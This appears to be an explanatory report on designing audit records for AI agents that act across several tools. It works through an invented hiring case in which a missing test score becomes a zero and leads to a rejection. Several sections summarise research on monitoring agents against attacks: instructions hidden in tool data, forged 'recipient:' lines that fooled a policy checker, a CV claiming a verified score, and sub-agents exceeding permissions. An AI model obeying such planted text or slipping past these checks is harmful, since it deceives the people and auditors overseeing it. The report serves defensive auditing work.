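# Designing reviewability into AI agents that act across several software tools

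## What reviewability means for agents that use several tools

A decision-making process is reviewable when the people who run it keep records that let others later work out how a particular decision was made and whether the process as a whole does what it should. Researchers developed the idea for automated decisions about credit, welfare, housing and jobs. AI agents make reviewability more necessary and harder to achieve, because an agent acts on its own conclusions, often inside software that several companies run.

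### Agents, tool calls, harnesses and traces

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. Importantly for review, *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* (Gray and Rice, 2026) adds that the system works with limited human intervention between steps.

The language model only produces text. The code around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action by running a loop. The harness first assembles the model's input from the instructions, the details of the case and a list of available tools. The model answers with a tool call, which is a request for another program to read or change something, such as fetching an applicant's test score. The harness sends the request to that program, adds the reply to the input and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer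 or the harness stops it.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, use "harness" broadly, to include permissions, memory, policy checks and hand-overs to people. They do so because the model only proposes an action, while the harness sets the conditions under which the proposal takes effect. The harness is also the obvious place to keep records, since the model's input and requests all pass through it. An action record is the stored entry for one action, with its inputs, purpose, authority, result and time. A trace is the set of linked action records from one run or case.

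The harness has only the request it sent and any response it received. If no response arrived, the trace alone cannot show whether the other program never received the request or received it and answered too late.

### What hiring agents do in 2026

Vendors now sell agents that do most of the early work of recruitment. Workable (2026) makes an applicant-tracking system, which is the employer's database of applications and their status. In March it announced an agent that finds, screens, messages and scores candidates and advances the best matches. Recruiters can set the thresholds, override a decision or pause the agent. Workday's agent, described in *Meet Talent Acquisition Agent* (2026), finds and grades candidates, books interviews and automates messages, but the recruiter decides who moves forward. Both descriptions are sales material, which is decent evidence of what employers can buy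 but much weaker evidence of how they use it.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has examined how employers use automated recruitment in general. Its report, *Recruitment rewired*, concludes that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions, without meaningful human involvement. The ICO published the report on 31 March 2026 after engaging with over 30 employers, according to *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman. Evidence from so few employers cannot support an estimate for the whole labour market, but the finding makes it hard to assume that a recruiter looks at every rejection before it goes out.

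Recruiters still work across several programs. Business Today's *Recruiters may soon stop searching for candidates* (2026) describes a typical path in which the request for a new hire arrives in an internal system, the search happens on LinkedIn, the applications sit in the applicant-tracking system, and screening and contact take place in other tools. LinkedIn designed its Hiring Assistant to bring more of this together, and Workable advertises an agent with no separate tools or disconnected data. Complete integration would solve part of the problem of scattered evidence. But employers often buy tests, calendars and email from other suppliers. Gray and Rice, for example, describe an employer who connects a scheduling agent to both the applicant-tracking system and email.

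### An invented hiring case

The following case, a running example, is invented. No real employer, vendor or candidate stands behind it.

On 5 March 2026 an employer's hiring agent requests a candidate's score from an assessment vendor. The request times out, and a retry also fails. The agent treats the missing score as zero. It marks the candidate as rejected in the applicant-tracking system, cancels an interview in the calendar and sends a rejection email. The candidate complains on 20 October 2026, 229 days later.

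Five systems took part, counting the platform on which the agent runs. Somebody who opened them one at a time would probably find something like this:

| System | What happened on 5 March 2026 | What a reviewer would probably find there |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment vendor's service | It returned no score to either request | One or two failed requests, or nothing at all |
| Applicant-tracking system | The candidate's status changed to "rejected" | The new status, a time and the account that made the change |
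| Calendar | The interview disappeared | A cancelled event |
| Email | A rejection went out | A sent message in the employer's name |
| Agent platform | Two requests failed and a zero took the place of the score | The whole sequence, if the platform recorded it and still has it |

Even if every entry in the first four rows is accurate, the reviewer would not learn from them why the employer turned the candidate down. The explanation is in the fifth system, in the step between a failed request and a number. After 229 days, it may no longer be there, since each system deletes its records on its own schedule.

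### Why five programs are harder to review than one score

To review a model that reads a job application and returns one score, a reviewer needs the input, the model version, the score and some account of what the employer did with it. If the model is deterministic, the reviewer can also run it again to check the score. This is rarely possible with agents built on language models because, as Gray and Rice point out, identical inputs to such a model will not always yield the same output. A later run therefore proves little about the original, and the reviewer has to rely on the record made at the time.

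That record tends to be fragmented. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as normal for agent deployments. When a deployment spans several vendors, each may hold only part of the trace. When people or programs copy an agent's output into a report, an email or a ticketing system, the technical details of its origin are usually lost. For example, the candidate can quote the rejection email word for word in October, but its text may contain nothing that links it to the run that produced it.

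Retries cause a subtler problem. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that sends an email after querying customer records. The log contains both actions but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a modified version on the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from one in which the agent worked around a rule. Nian and colleagues find that current traces seldom represent retries, fallbacks, approvals and hand-overs as identifiable phases. They also consider it an unsolved problem that a phase missing from the record may not have happened or may not have been recorded. This ambiguity is decisive in the hiring case. A log that keeps only the final value makes a candidate who took the test and scored zero look identical to one whose score never arrived, though only the second has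 a strong complaint.

The authority for an action can also pass through several people and tools. A recruiter may have switched the agent on for this vacancy, an administrator may have given it access to the mail server weeks earlier, and the agent may have acted under either person's account, but neither of them decided to reject this candidate. Nian and colleagues describe the general form of this problem, in which one agent delegates a task to a second, which calls a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service. The log records the second agent as the caller but omits the first agent and how the add-on was chosen.

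These difficulties make each other worse because the steps depend on each other. Gray and Rice warn that when an agent works through several steps, the risk from any single error compounds across the chain. One unanswered request led to a false score, then a status, then a cancelled appointment and a letter, and each later step relied on the earlier result without a check.

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agent systems to see which functions of the harness a reader could clearly make out. Of these, 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. The documents described how to watch an agent far more often than how to stop it, correct it or dispute what it did. The way the agent reaches its tools was clear in 40 documents and monitoring traces in 37. The points at which a person or a rule can stop the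 agent were clear in only 6, a check independent of the agent in 4, recovery from a wrong action in 2, and a way for affected people to challenge such an action in 1. Shi and DiFranzo picked documents rich in technical detail, so the sample does not represent the field, and some controls may exist that nobody has described in public.

### The framework of Cobbe, Lee and Singh

The most developed account of what a reviewable process needs, *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021), predates the current generation of agents. It defines reviewability in terms of "technical and organisational record-keeping and logging mechanisms". These must expose the information that people need, in the given context, to assess an algorithmic system, its surroundings and its outputs. The assessment may concern legal compliance, correct functioning, or anything else the employer or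 another responsible party is accountable for. Organisational records matter as much as technical ones, so the record for a hiring agent should include the minutes of the meeting that approved it as well as its logs.

The reviewability approach comes from English administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions. A court reviewing such a decision generally asks whether the process was lawful, not whether the outcome was right. The official whom the law names as decision-maker may take advice but may not hand the decision over entirely. The official must consider all relevant information, ignore irrelevant information, and not rely on information that is factually wrong. Even the appearance of bias is a defect. Officials have no general duty to give reasons, but courts have still reviewed life-and-death decisions by looking at what went into them and how officials handled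 it.

Cobbe and colleagues borrow the public-law practice of treating a decision as a process that someone can inspect at many points, but they do not claim that private companies must meet these legal standards. The analogy still fits the hiring case closely. The zero was relevant information that was factually wrong, and a reviewer could establish that from the inputs alone, without knowing how the language model works.

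This is also central to Cobbe and colleagues' argument that explaining the model is not enough. Much research on accountable AI tries to make models interpretable. They accept that this helps with some tasks, such as engineering the model, but observe that problems often start in the purpose for which people use a system, a careless assumption during design, or the organisation around it. They also object that such explanations put the burden on a person who had little choice about facing the system and must now understand it to challenge it. Suppose the employer gave the complaining candidate a flawless explanation of the model's output: the candidate was rejected for a score of zero. This would be true, but it wouldn't show where the zero came from. The input that the model received would be more useful evidence. If the harness had already written a zero into it, a programmer's default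 value caused the rejection. If the field was empty, the model supplied the zero. These faults need different repairs, and different people are probably responsible for them.

Their framework divides the life of an automated process into four stages, each with its own records.

- **Commissioning** covers the definition of the problem, the assessment of likely impacts, and procurement. For the hiring agent this is where a reviewer would look for the reason the employer wanted it, and for any discussion of what it should do when a score is missing.
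- **Model building** runs from data collection and preparation through training to testing. An employer that rents a language model did none of this and depends on what its suppliers will disclose. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want contracts under which a customer can audit suppliers or compel them to provide information, and they cite an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated a rent subsidy, because the system belonged to a third party and intellectual property law protected it.
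- **Decision-making** includes deployment, everyday use and consequences. The failed requests, the zero, the cancelled interview and the email all fall here.
- **Investigation** consists of audits and disclosures. The complaint of 20 October opens this stage, and the employer should record who looked at which records and what it told the candidate.

For the third stage, they insist on recording what actually happens, because manuals and workflow diagrams stop matching daily practice. An employer's written procedure might require a person to look at every missing score, but it would not show that anyone did.

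### Enough information, and too much

Cobbe and colleagues argue that the employer should not log everything. Storage is one problem, but privacy is more serious, since a complete record of a hiring process contains a lot of personal data that a leak could expose or a law enforcement agency might want. Their most interesting objection is that too many records can hide what a reviewer is looking for. They draw on work by Stohl and colleagues on the "transparency paradox", in which more visibility produces less understanding, either because someone deliberately buries the important records or because nobody considered who would have to read them. Partial records can also mislead reviewers about where the fault lies. In the invented case, a reviewer who read only the applicant-tracking system's records would see what looked like a poor candidate.

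In place of volume they propose four tests for the information that a process keeps and provides:

1. It is *relevant* to the people who will have to give an account and to those who will receive it.
2. It is *accurate*, by which they mean correct, complete and representative.
3. It is *proportionate* to the degree of detail that the account calls for.
4. It is *comprehensible* to its audience.

An entry that reads "score: 0" fails the second test. A full dump of the model's inputs and outputs might pass it but fail the fourth for a candidate, and perhaps the third for anyone who isn't an engineer. Shi and DiFranzo reach a compatible answer for agents, which is to give developers, auditors and affected people different views of the same action, all tied to one identifier and one underlying record.

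The tests don't settle which details will turn out to be relevant. Somebody must make that hard judgement in advance, and a designer might have thought the missing score too trivial to keep. Cobbe and colleagues offer a method for thinking this through stage by stage, but they deliberately do not prescribe a list of details to keep.

### Accountability, auditability, auditing and monitoring

Writers on agents use several related terms, and the differences between them matter in practice. Accountability is a relationship between people or institutions. Cobbe and colleagues follow the political scientist Mark Bovens, for whom an actor owes an account to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the public, and the forum can question the account and attach consequences to it. Nian and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for an auditor's ability to determine whether a system complied with policy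 and who was responsible for a violation. The broader sense suits the hiring case better, because an employer could establish exactly what went wrong on 5 March, file the finding and never reply to the candidate. Shi and DiFranzo make the same point about logs, which may serve as evidence in an accountability procedure but do not replace it.

Auditability is a property of a system, while auditing is the work of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Nian and colleagues call a system auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible, and they split this requirement into five dimensions. They hold that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Auditability does seem necessary, but theirs is a position paper, and they acknowledge that they have not yet carried out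 an end-to-end audit of any deployed system.

Ordinary monitoring, or observability, helps operators keep a service running. A dashboard for the hiring agent might have shown two timeouts on 5 March, followed by three successful tool calls and a completed run. An engineer would see a brief fault from which the agent recovered. The dashboard would not necessarily show whether the employer's policy allowed a rejection without a score, or who had approved the agent's power to reject applicants.

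Reviewability is broader than auditability because it covers the organisation as well as the machine. With a well-built agent platform, a reviewer could prove that a zero replaced the missing score, but would need the records of the people who bought, configured and switched on the agent to learn why nobody had given it a rule for missing scores. The trade publication TechTarget's *AI hiring needs a decision trail* likewise starts an employer's trail with buying and configuration decisions, before the first candidate enters the system.

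## What the record of each action must contain

When the candidate complains on 20 October, the employer has to reach a verdict on something an agent did in March. Nian and colleagues break such a verdict into five parts, each of which depends on a different property of the record: the action under review (action recoverability), the context in which it happened (lifecycle coverage), whether it complied with a stated rule (policy checkability), who was responsible (responsibility attribution), and what protects the evidence (evidence integrity). They attach metrics to each property, so an employer can estimate how good a log is.

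### Coverage and fidelity

Action recoverability is the degree to which a reviewer can reconstruct the actions that matter. These include tool calls, database queries, approvals and hand-overs to other agents, but not everything that goes on inside the model. The deployer draws up the list. Nian and colleagues then use two numbers:

- action coverage rate = relevant actions with at least some information in the record ÷ all relevant actions
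- record fidelity = the average, over the actions that do appear, of (fields recovered ÷ fields needed to reconstruct the action)

Suppose the employer's agent platform logs the score the agent used and every change it makes in another program, but not its requests for information. Suppose also that six actions count as relevant and that each needs four fields: the input, its source, the result and the time.

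| Relevant action on 5 March | Fields in the log | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| First request for the score | No entry | – |
| Second request for the score | No entry | – |
| A zero takes the place of the score | Result ("score = 0") | 1/4 |
| The status changes to "rejected" | Input, result, time | 3/4 |
| The interview disappears from the calendar | Input, result, time | 3/4 |
| The rejection email goes out | Input, result, time | 3/4 |

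Coverage is 4/6, or 67%. Fidelity is (1/4 + 3/4 + 3/4 + 3/4) ÷ 4, or 62.5%. The employer needs both numbers because a log that recorded only the name of each tool would have perfect coverage and almost no fidelity.

These mediocre figures understate the log's problems. Fidelity gives every field the same weight, so the source of the zero, which the whole complaint depends on, counts no more than the time of the calendar entry. The list of relevant actions matters just as much, and a coverage rate means little unless that list is public. If the employer had listed only the three actions that change another program, the same log would have 100% coverage and 75% fidelity.

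### Missing phases

Lifecycle phase coverage applies the same idea to phases of a run, such as a retry, a fallback or an approval. A phase is observed if a reviewer can infer from the record both that it happened and what kind of phase it was, and coverage is the share of phases that are observed. Gap burden is how much of the run, in steps or in time, falls in unobserved phases. Nian and colleagues want both measures because the record of a run with 90% phase coverage might be missing one step or a thousand.

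The hiring run had four phases: a request, a retry, a fallback to zero, and a rejection made up of three steps. Only the rejection is visible in the log. The log includes the entry "score = 0" but doesn't mark it as a fallback. Phase coverage is therefore 25% and the gap burden is three steps. These figures are a much better warning than the 67% above.

Nobody can calculate any of these metrics without knowing what really happened, and in October nobody knows. The metrics are more useful before launch, when the employer can stage a run, make the assessment service time out on purpose, and compare the log with the known sequence of events.

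Phase coverage also counts only phases that took place, so the absence of an approval doesn't affect it. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase to distinguish phases that never happened from those that happened but weren't recorded. For approvals, a field that the harness must always fill in, if only with "none requested", would be simpler and provide most of the same benefit.

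### A rule that the log cannot decide

Suppose the employer's rule is "no rejection without a valid assessment score". Nian and colleagues would call this a structural rule, meaning that a program can check it against the record without interpreting free text. The check has three possible outcomes: the action complied, the action violated the rule, or the record doesn't contain enough information to decide.

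They prove a short proposition about the undecidable case. Let *F* be the set of fields that a rule requires. If any field in *F* is missing from the entries for all the steps in the run that could help to decide the rule, the rule is undecidable. This follows from the definition, under which a rule is decidable only if those entries together contain every field in *F*.

For the hiring rule, *F* contains at least the rejection, the score the agent used, and the origin of that score. The employer's log contains the rejection and "score = 0", but not the score's origin.

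A genuine zero and a missing score leave identical log entries. A rejection for a genuine zero complies with the rule, but the rejection on 5 March, which was for a missing score, violated it. A program that reads only the log must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

One extra field would be enough to answer the question, but more entries of the same kind would not help, even if the employer kept every status change and email for ten years. The field need not be in the entry for the rejection. Because the proposition considers the entries together, a record of the two unanswered requests would also be enough, provided that a reviewer could link them to this candidate and this run.

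Nian and colleagues call the proposition "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from their definition of decidability. That definition is slightly too strict. Suppose the rule required both a valid score and a recruiter's approval. A log showing that the recruiter had refused would establish a violation, wherever the score came from, but the rule would still be undecidable under the formal definition. This hardly matters for designing a record, because the designer can't know in advance which part of the rule an agent will break.

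Some checkers don't allow for an undecidable outcome. *AgentLTL* (2026) presents a framework that tests whether agents follow procedures by checking a record of each tool call's name, arguments and result. If a call never appears in the trace, its position is undefined, and any condition that depends on an undefined value counts as false. This is reasonable when the trace is complete, as the framework assumes, but it would give badly wrong results on the employer's log. Because that log leaves out all requests for information, the condition "a score came back before the rejection" would be false for every candidate, even if one had.

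Two further metrics come from this part of the framework. The structural policy decidability rate is the share of an employer's rules that the record can decide. Suppose the employer also requires human approval for rejections, wants the status change to come before the email, and forbids emails at night. The log has times but no approvals, so it can decide only the rules on order and night emails, which are two of the four, or 50%. The other two are the ones a rejected candidate would care about. Audit detection latency is the time between a violation and the earliest moment at which someone could establish it from the record. With a good record this would be seconds, even though the complaint took 229 days to arrive. With the employer's log it is undefined, because nobody could establish the violation from that log.

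### Responsibility, integrity and the missing thresholds

Responsibility attribution is the degree to which a reviewer can trace an action back to whoever initiated it. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the entire chain survives, and a partial chain counts as a failure. If the employer's log names only the agent's service account, its completeness is zero. Evidence integrity is how well the record is protected against undetected changes, which Nian and colleagues grade on a four-step scale from no protection to digital signatures. The other properties depend on it, because even a detailed record is worth little if somebody could have changed "no response" to "0" in September.

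They call a run auditable under a given set of rules if it reaches a required level on seven of these metrics. They leave each deployer to choose the levels and admit that they have no method for doing so. For a hiring agent, it would make sense to require that the record be enough to tell whether each rule about rejections was followed, and to give much less weight to the averages.

### What the scan of six projects measured

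Nian and colleagues did not score any existing agent on these metrics. Their indirect evidence is a scan of six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner, Agent Audit, searches an agent's code and configuration for security flaws without running the agent. It produced 617 findings and classed 269 (44%) as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without validating it.

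These findings measure security, which doesn't determine how good a project's log is. A project could validate every input and still log nothing. Nian and colleagues say the findings are not auditability metrics, but they argue that a system that fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. This is plausible for tampering, since an attacker who can run commands through a badly written tool may also be able to reach the logs. But the argument has little bearing on whether a log has a field for where a score came from.

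The count itself is also hard to interpret. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) reports that its scanner found 40 of 42 known flaws in 22 code samples and raised 6 false alarms. Results were much noisier when Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, a large open-source personal assistant. Automatic sorting classed 615 of the 680 raw findings as likely false positives. Most concerned privileges that OpenClaw grants to its extensions on purpose. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a flaw in the code may be impossible to trigger in a running agent. It reports that on LangFlow, a program for building agents, its own rival tool found 11 vulnerabilities confirmed by execution and Agent Audit found none. Neither OpenClaw nor LangFlow was among the six projects, so the share of the 617 findings that an attacker could exploit is unknown.

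### A full record of the rejection

Several groups have published lists of what an agent's log should hold, and the lists overlap heavily. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, use eight groups of fields:

1. the action that the model proposed
2. the policy checks on it
3. any human approval
4. what actually ran
5. what changed as a result
6. the sources of the information involved
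7. the versions of the code
8. any delegation from another agent

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says the record should also include the task or instruction that connects the action to a purpose a person approved. TechTarget, writing about hiring, says the record should show what the human reviewer saw and what that person accepted, rejected or edited.

A record of the rejection that drew on all of these might look like the following. The details are invented and assume that the harness, not the model, supplied the zero.

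| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 5 March 2026, 14:03:19 UTC, by the harness's clock |
| Proposed action | Change candidate 4471 from "interview booked" to "rejected"; stated reason: score 0, pass mark 60 |
| Action as sent | Same as proposed |
| Inputs and their sources | Application form, from the applicant-tracking system; pass mark, from the vacancy settings; score 0, from a default in the harness, with no score received from the vendor |
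| Retries | Requests to the vendor at 14:02:11 and 14:02:41; no response to either within 30 seconds |
| Versions | Language model and its version; prompt template 12; harness 3.4; assessment connector 1.9 |
| Purpose | Reject applicants for this vacancy whose assessment score is below the pass mark |
| Rule check | None; no rule on missing scores in force |
| Authority | The agent's service account and its permission to change a status; the name of the recruiter who switched the agent on for this vacancy |
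| Approval | None requested, none given |
| What a reviewer saw | Nothing; no person looked at the case before the rejection |
| Result | The applicant-tracking system confirmed the new status at 14:03:20 |

With the row on inputs, a reviewer can apply the rule about valid scores and see that the zero came from the harness, not the model.

The record should contain both the proposed action and the action as sent, because the two will sometimes differ. A recruiter might change "rejected" to "on hold", or a policy check might remove an argument. A log with only the proposal would then record an action that never happened.

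The row on what a reviewer saw matters once a person is involved. Bindschaedler and colleagues store the approver's identity, the time and the text of the approval request. Suppose a recruiter had clicked "approve" on a screen that read "Score: 0. Recommendation: reject". The click would prove little, because the recruiter could not have known that the vendor never answered. If the screen had read "No score received", approving would have been a serious mistake by the recruiter. A log with only the approver's name and the time would look the same in both cases.

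Versions are easy to leave out of the record because everybody knows them at the time, but the employer may have replaced the prompt, the model and the harness several times before anyone reviews the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore store digests of the agent program and of the code that wraps each tool. The example entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) also includes the version of the policy that authorised the call, and links to the session, the agent's plan and the permission it used.

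Separate fields also make the record searchable. Once the employer understands what went wrong on 5 March, it has to find every other candidate whose score came from the default, which takes one query if the record has a field for the score's source. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested such searches on synthetic data. When they looked up delegations, every result of a structured query was relevant, compared with about 8% of plain text search results. For policy checks, about 1% of the text search results were relevant.

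An action record can't hold everything a reviewer might need. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a record that links technical decisions to organisational ones, including owners, approvals and waivers. The organisational evidence belongs in the project's files, and the action record only needs a pointer to it.

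### Why the harness should write the record

The harness should fill in such a record, although asking the model to summarize its work would be easier. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, have the harness write every record because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. In the hiring case, the model might well write "the candidate scored 0 in the assessment", which would match the input it received but still be false.

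The harness should record each action's inputs and their sources, the proposed and actual calls, retries, responses, times, versions and the permission used. It should also save the approval with the text shown on the reviewer's screen. The harness copies the purpose and the names of responsible people from settings that someone filled in earlier. Only the stated reason for the action has to come from the model, and the record should label it as the model's text.

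Bindschaedler and colleagues go further and leave the model's reasoning out of the record. The reasoning's form varies between providers and versions, it may contain private or proprietary material, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Omitting it has a drawback, since a line such as "no score available, assuming zero" would have led a reviewer straight to the fault. But an empty score in the inputs and a zero in the proposed action would show the same thing more reliably, so reviewers don't need the reasoning to find this kind of fault.

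A harness can also produce a bad record. If a programmer wrote a default value as an unlabeled zero, the harness will log an unlabeled zero, so whoever writes a default value has to write its label too. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not promise that every event reaches their recorder. Shah and Kathrotia list unlogged side channels as an open problem, which for the employer would include a general-purpose script that an agent uses to send email instead of the email tool. They also assume that nobody has compromised the harness.

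### Approvals and timestamps in existing traces

Shah and Kathrotia argue that current traces are inadequate, citing a replay study in which existing logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps. That study, from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), supports a narrower claim than the citation might suggest.

Kekatos and colleagues used only existing records of agent runs, taken from three research benchmarks, and checked them with a program that tests sequences of events against formal rules. Each of their five general rules required an earlier approval for a risky action, such as a deletion, a payment or a message to an outsider. The records contained almost no explicit approvals. There were none in 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. There were 6 in 483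 attack sequences from STAC, which builds harmful outcomes out of harmless-looking calls, and 2 in 571 records from R-Judge, a set of agent records with safety labels. All three benchmarks preserve the order of events but not when they happened.

If the record omits approvals, the rule "no payment without approval" flags every payment. Rules applied to records with this gap flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the STAC sequences, but also 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%). An employer that required approval for rejecting job applicants but didn't record it would get an alert for every rejection, including those a recruiter had properly approved.

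Approvals are missing from the AgentDojo logs because the user gives one instruction at the start and the agent then works alone, so nobody has a chance to approve anything. As a control, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated airline and retail customers in which the agent must ask before it changes a booking or an order. In 52.5% of those runs, the user gave explicit permission before the change.

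The study shows that three collections of test data lack approvals, largely because of how their designers set up the conversations, but it does not measure how often commercial agent platforms fail to record approvals. The employer's approval field will likewise stay empty unless the process includes a step where the agent stops and asks for approval.

Kekatos and colleagues also measured what individual fields contribute, using AgentDojo's banking tasks. Given only the type of action, the checker caught 79.2% of successful attacks and flagged 44% of harmless runs. Given the payee's identity as well, it could allow payments to known payees, and it caught 70% of attacks and flagged 24% of harmless runs. There were only 25 harmless runs, so the drop in false alarms was only from 11 to 6. They could not test the value of approvals or times, because none of the 1,545 runs in this part of the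 study included either.

Kekatos and colleagues' most useful result for record design concerns forged sources. Their checker treated a payee as known if the account number had appeared earlier in a structured line, such as "recipient:" followed by the number. When they planted one such line with the attacker's account number, 94% of the banking runs that the checker had flagged now passed. They then changed the rule so that a payee counted as known only if a lookup the agent had actually made returned the account number. The trick stopped working entirely, and the checker caught as many attacks as before. The two versions had performed identically on clean data, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the weakness.

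A candidate could try something similar by adding "Assessment score: 95, verified by the vendor" to a CV, so the harness should record a score as the vendor's only if it arrived in response to the harness's own request. This would not help if an attacker controlled the vendor's service, a case that Kekatos and colleagues also exclude from their claim.

The paper ends with a proposal for twelve fields per event, including a timestamp, an approval identifier and the state before and after the action. In the record above, the state before the action is "interview booked", so the employer would know what to restore if it decided to undo the rejection.

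### The test on 240 trajectories

Shah and Kathrotia tested how much a fuller record helps. They observe that information often goes wrong when the harness moves it from one place to another, between the tool calls that most logs capture. They distinguish eight such transfers, including putting a tool's reply into the model's input, shortening a long conversation, saving something to memory, and passing a task to another agent. The zero in the hiring case arose in such a transfer, when a failed request became a number in the model's input.

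They built a program that writes a record at each transfer and ran it on 240 multi-step trajectories. Half were clean. The other half contained an injected fault, with 20 trajectories for each of six kinds:

- hidden instructions with a forged source
- user constraints lost when the harness shortened the conversation
- memories that had lost the limits on their use
- an old approval used again after a rollback
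- a rollback that left old data on the model's server
- a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions or handled tainted data

The comparison included lifecycle traces based on OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for monitoring software, and a log that contained only tool calls. In the table, recall is the share of faulty trajectories that the checks flagged, and false positives are the share of clean trajectories flagged. Step attribution is the share of faulty trajectories whose records showed the exact step where the fault began.

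| Record | Recall | False positives | Step attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool-call log | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The lifecycle traces had no lasting record of approvals, so the checks flagged many privileged actions that someone had approved. Checks on the tool-call log raised no false alarms but missed five in six faults. Fixed checks, such as comparing identifiers before and after a step, found most faults when they had the transfer records. They missed only cases in which the harness had shortened a conversation and, in rewording it, removed a user's constraint. A language model could detect some of these by comparing the two versions.

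Shah and Kathrotia then removed groups of fields from the full record. Step attribution fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the links between inputs and outputs, to 65.0% without the fields for approvals and for the state of the model's server, and to 83.3% without the before-and-after comparison of rewritten text. The input-output links mattered most, which is consistent with the hiring case, where the crucial missing fact is the origin of an input.

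But the gap between 16.7% and 98.3% probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use, because Shah and Kathrotia created both the faults and the schema. One fault is an approval used twice, and the schema has a counter for how often the agent has used an approval. Another is a server that keeps old data after a rollback, and the schema has a field for that too. The near-perfect result is good evidence that the fields work on the faults they were made for, but poor evidence of how well they would work on the faults an employer will meet. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that the method still needs broader testing with live models in production.

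The six kinds of fault did not include a tool that fails without reporting an error. Shah and Kathrotia cite a separate benchmark, ToolMaze, in which agents recovered worst when a tool returned plausible but wrong data without an error code. A zero in place of a missing score is a very similar fault. Labeling the source of each input should expose it, but this test did not measure whether it does.

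Recording the fields as text takes so little storage and time that neither is a good reason to leave them out. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes and took a median of 22 millionths of a second to write, while a call to a language model typically takes seconds. Their checks by a language model take longer, since each one adds another call. Images need much more storage. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that full screenshots for a thousand transfers would take up hundreds of megabytes or more, against about half a megabyte for the text records. To record what the reviewer saw, an employer could usually save the words on the screen and the version of the page layout instead of a screenshot.

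## Stating the purpose of each automated action

The record of the rejection on 5 March gives its purpose as rejecting applicants for this vacancy whose assessment score is below the pass mark. Read literally, that purpose covers the agent's action, because zero is below 60. A reviewer who thought the rejection improper would have to argue that the employer meant a score from the vendor. By October, the employer could just as easily argue that it meant any number in the field.

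To decide whether an action was proper, a reviewer needs a standard that was set before the action and is precise enough that the action could fail to meet it. Permissions are too broad for this, because an account that is allowed to change statuses is allowed to make improper status changes too. A purpose written after a complaint doesn't work either, because its author already knows which action it has to justify. The reason the model attaches to its proposal is also unsuitable, because it describes the action and can't also be the test of it.

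### Purpose limitation in data protection law

Data protection law already contains a version of this requirement. The purpose limitation principle in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to later use it in ways incompatible with them. Article 30 makes most larger organisations keep a record of processing, listing those purposes, the kinds of data, the people concerned and the recipients. UK law has equivalent duties.

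The ICO audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools and reported in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) that some tools collected far more personal information than necessary and kept it indefinitely to build databases of potential candidates without their knowledge. Data about people who had applied for one job was then used for another purpose. The ICO expects organisations to maintain two documents that would reveal such a change: a data-flow map, which traces where each item of data comes from and goes, and the record of processing, which gives the reason for having it.

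Both are too coarse for judging an agent's actions. An entry such as "recruitment: assessing applicants" covers a whole department for years. Purpose limitation also governs the use of personal data, but the harm on 5 March came mostly from the effects of the agent's actions: a changed status, a cancelled interview and an email. An agent therefore needs a stated purpose for each type of action. That purpose should be narrower than the entry in the record of processing and should cover effects as well as data.

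### Purpose statements for scoring, rejecting and notifying

A program can check a purpose against an action record once somebody breaks the purpose into parts that the program can compare. The table breaks down the purposes of three actions in the hiring case. As before, the details are invented.

| | Score | Reject | Notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Obtain the applicant's test result for this vacancy | End applications whose test result is below the pass mark | Tell the applicant the outcome |
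| Action type | Request a result and store it | Change a status to "rejected"; cancel the interview | Send one email from template 7 |
| Permitted data | Application number; the vendor's reply | The result and its source; the pass mark | Name, email address, status |
| Permitted effects | One new score in the applicant-tracking system | One status and one calendar entry, both for this applicant | One message to the address on the application |
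| Conditions | The vendor replied to the harness's own request; otherwise leave the score empty and alert a recruiter | The score came from the vendor and is below the pass mark | The rejection met its own conditions |
| Expiry | The vacancy closes | The vacancy closes | Seven days after the rejection |

Under these statements, the run on 5 March should have stopped at the second timeout, with an empty score and an alert. If a faulty default had still produced a zero, the conditions for rejecting would have caught it, because they require a separate check of where the score came from. Without the expiry, an agent that somebody forgot to switch off could keep rejecting late applicants against the pass mark for a job that no longer exists.

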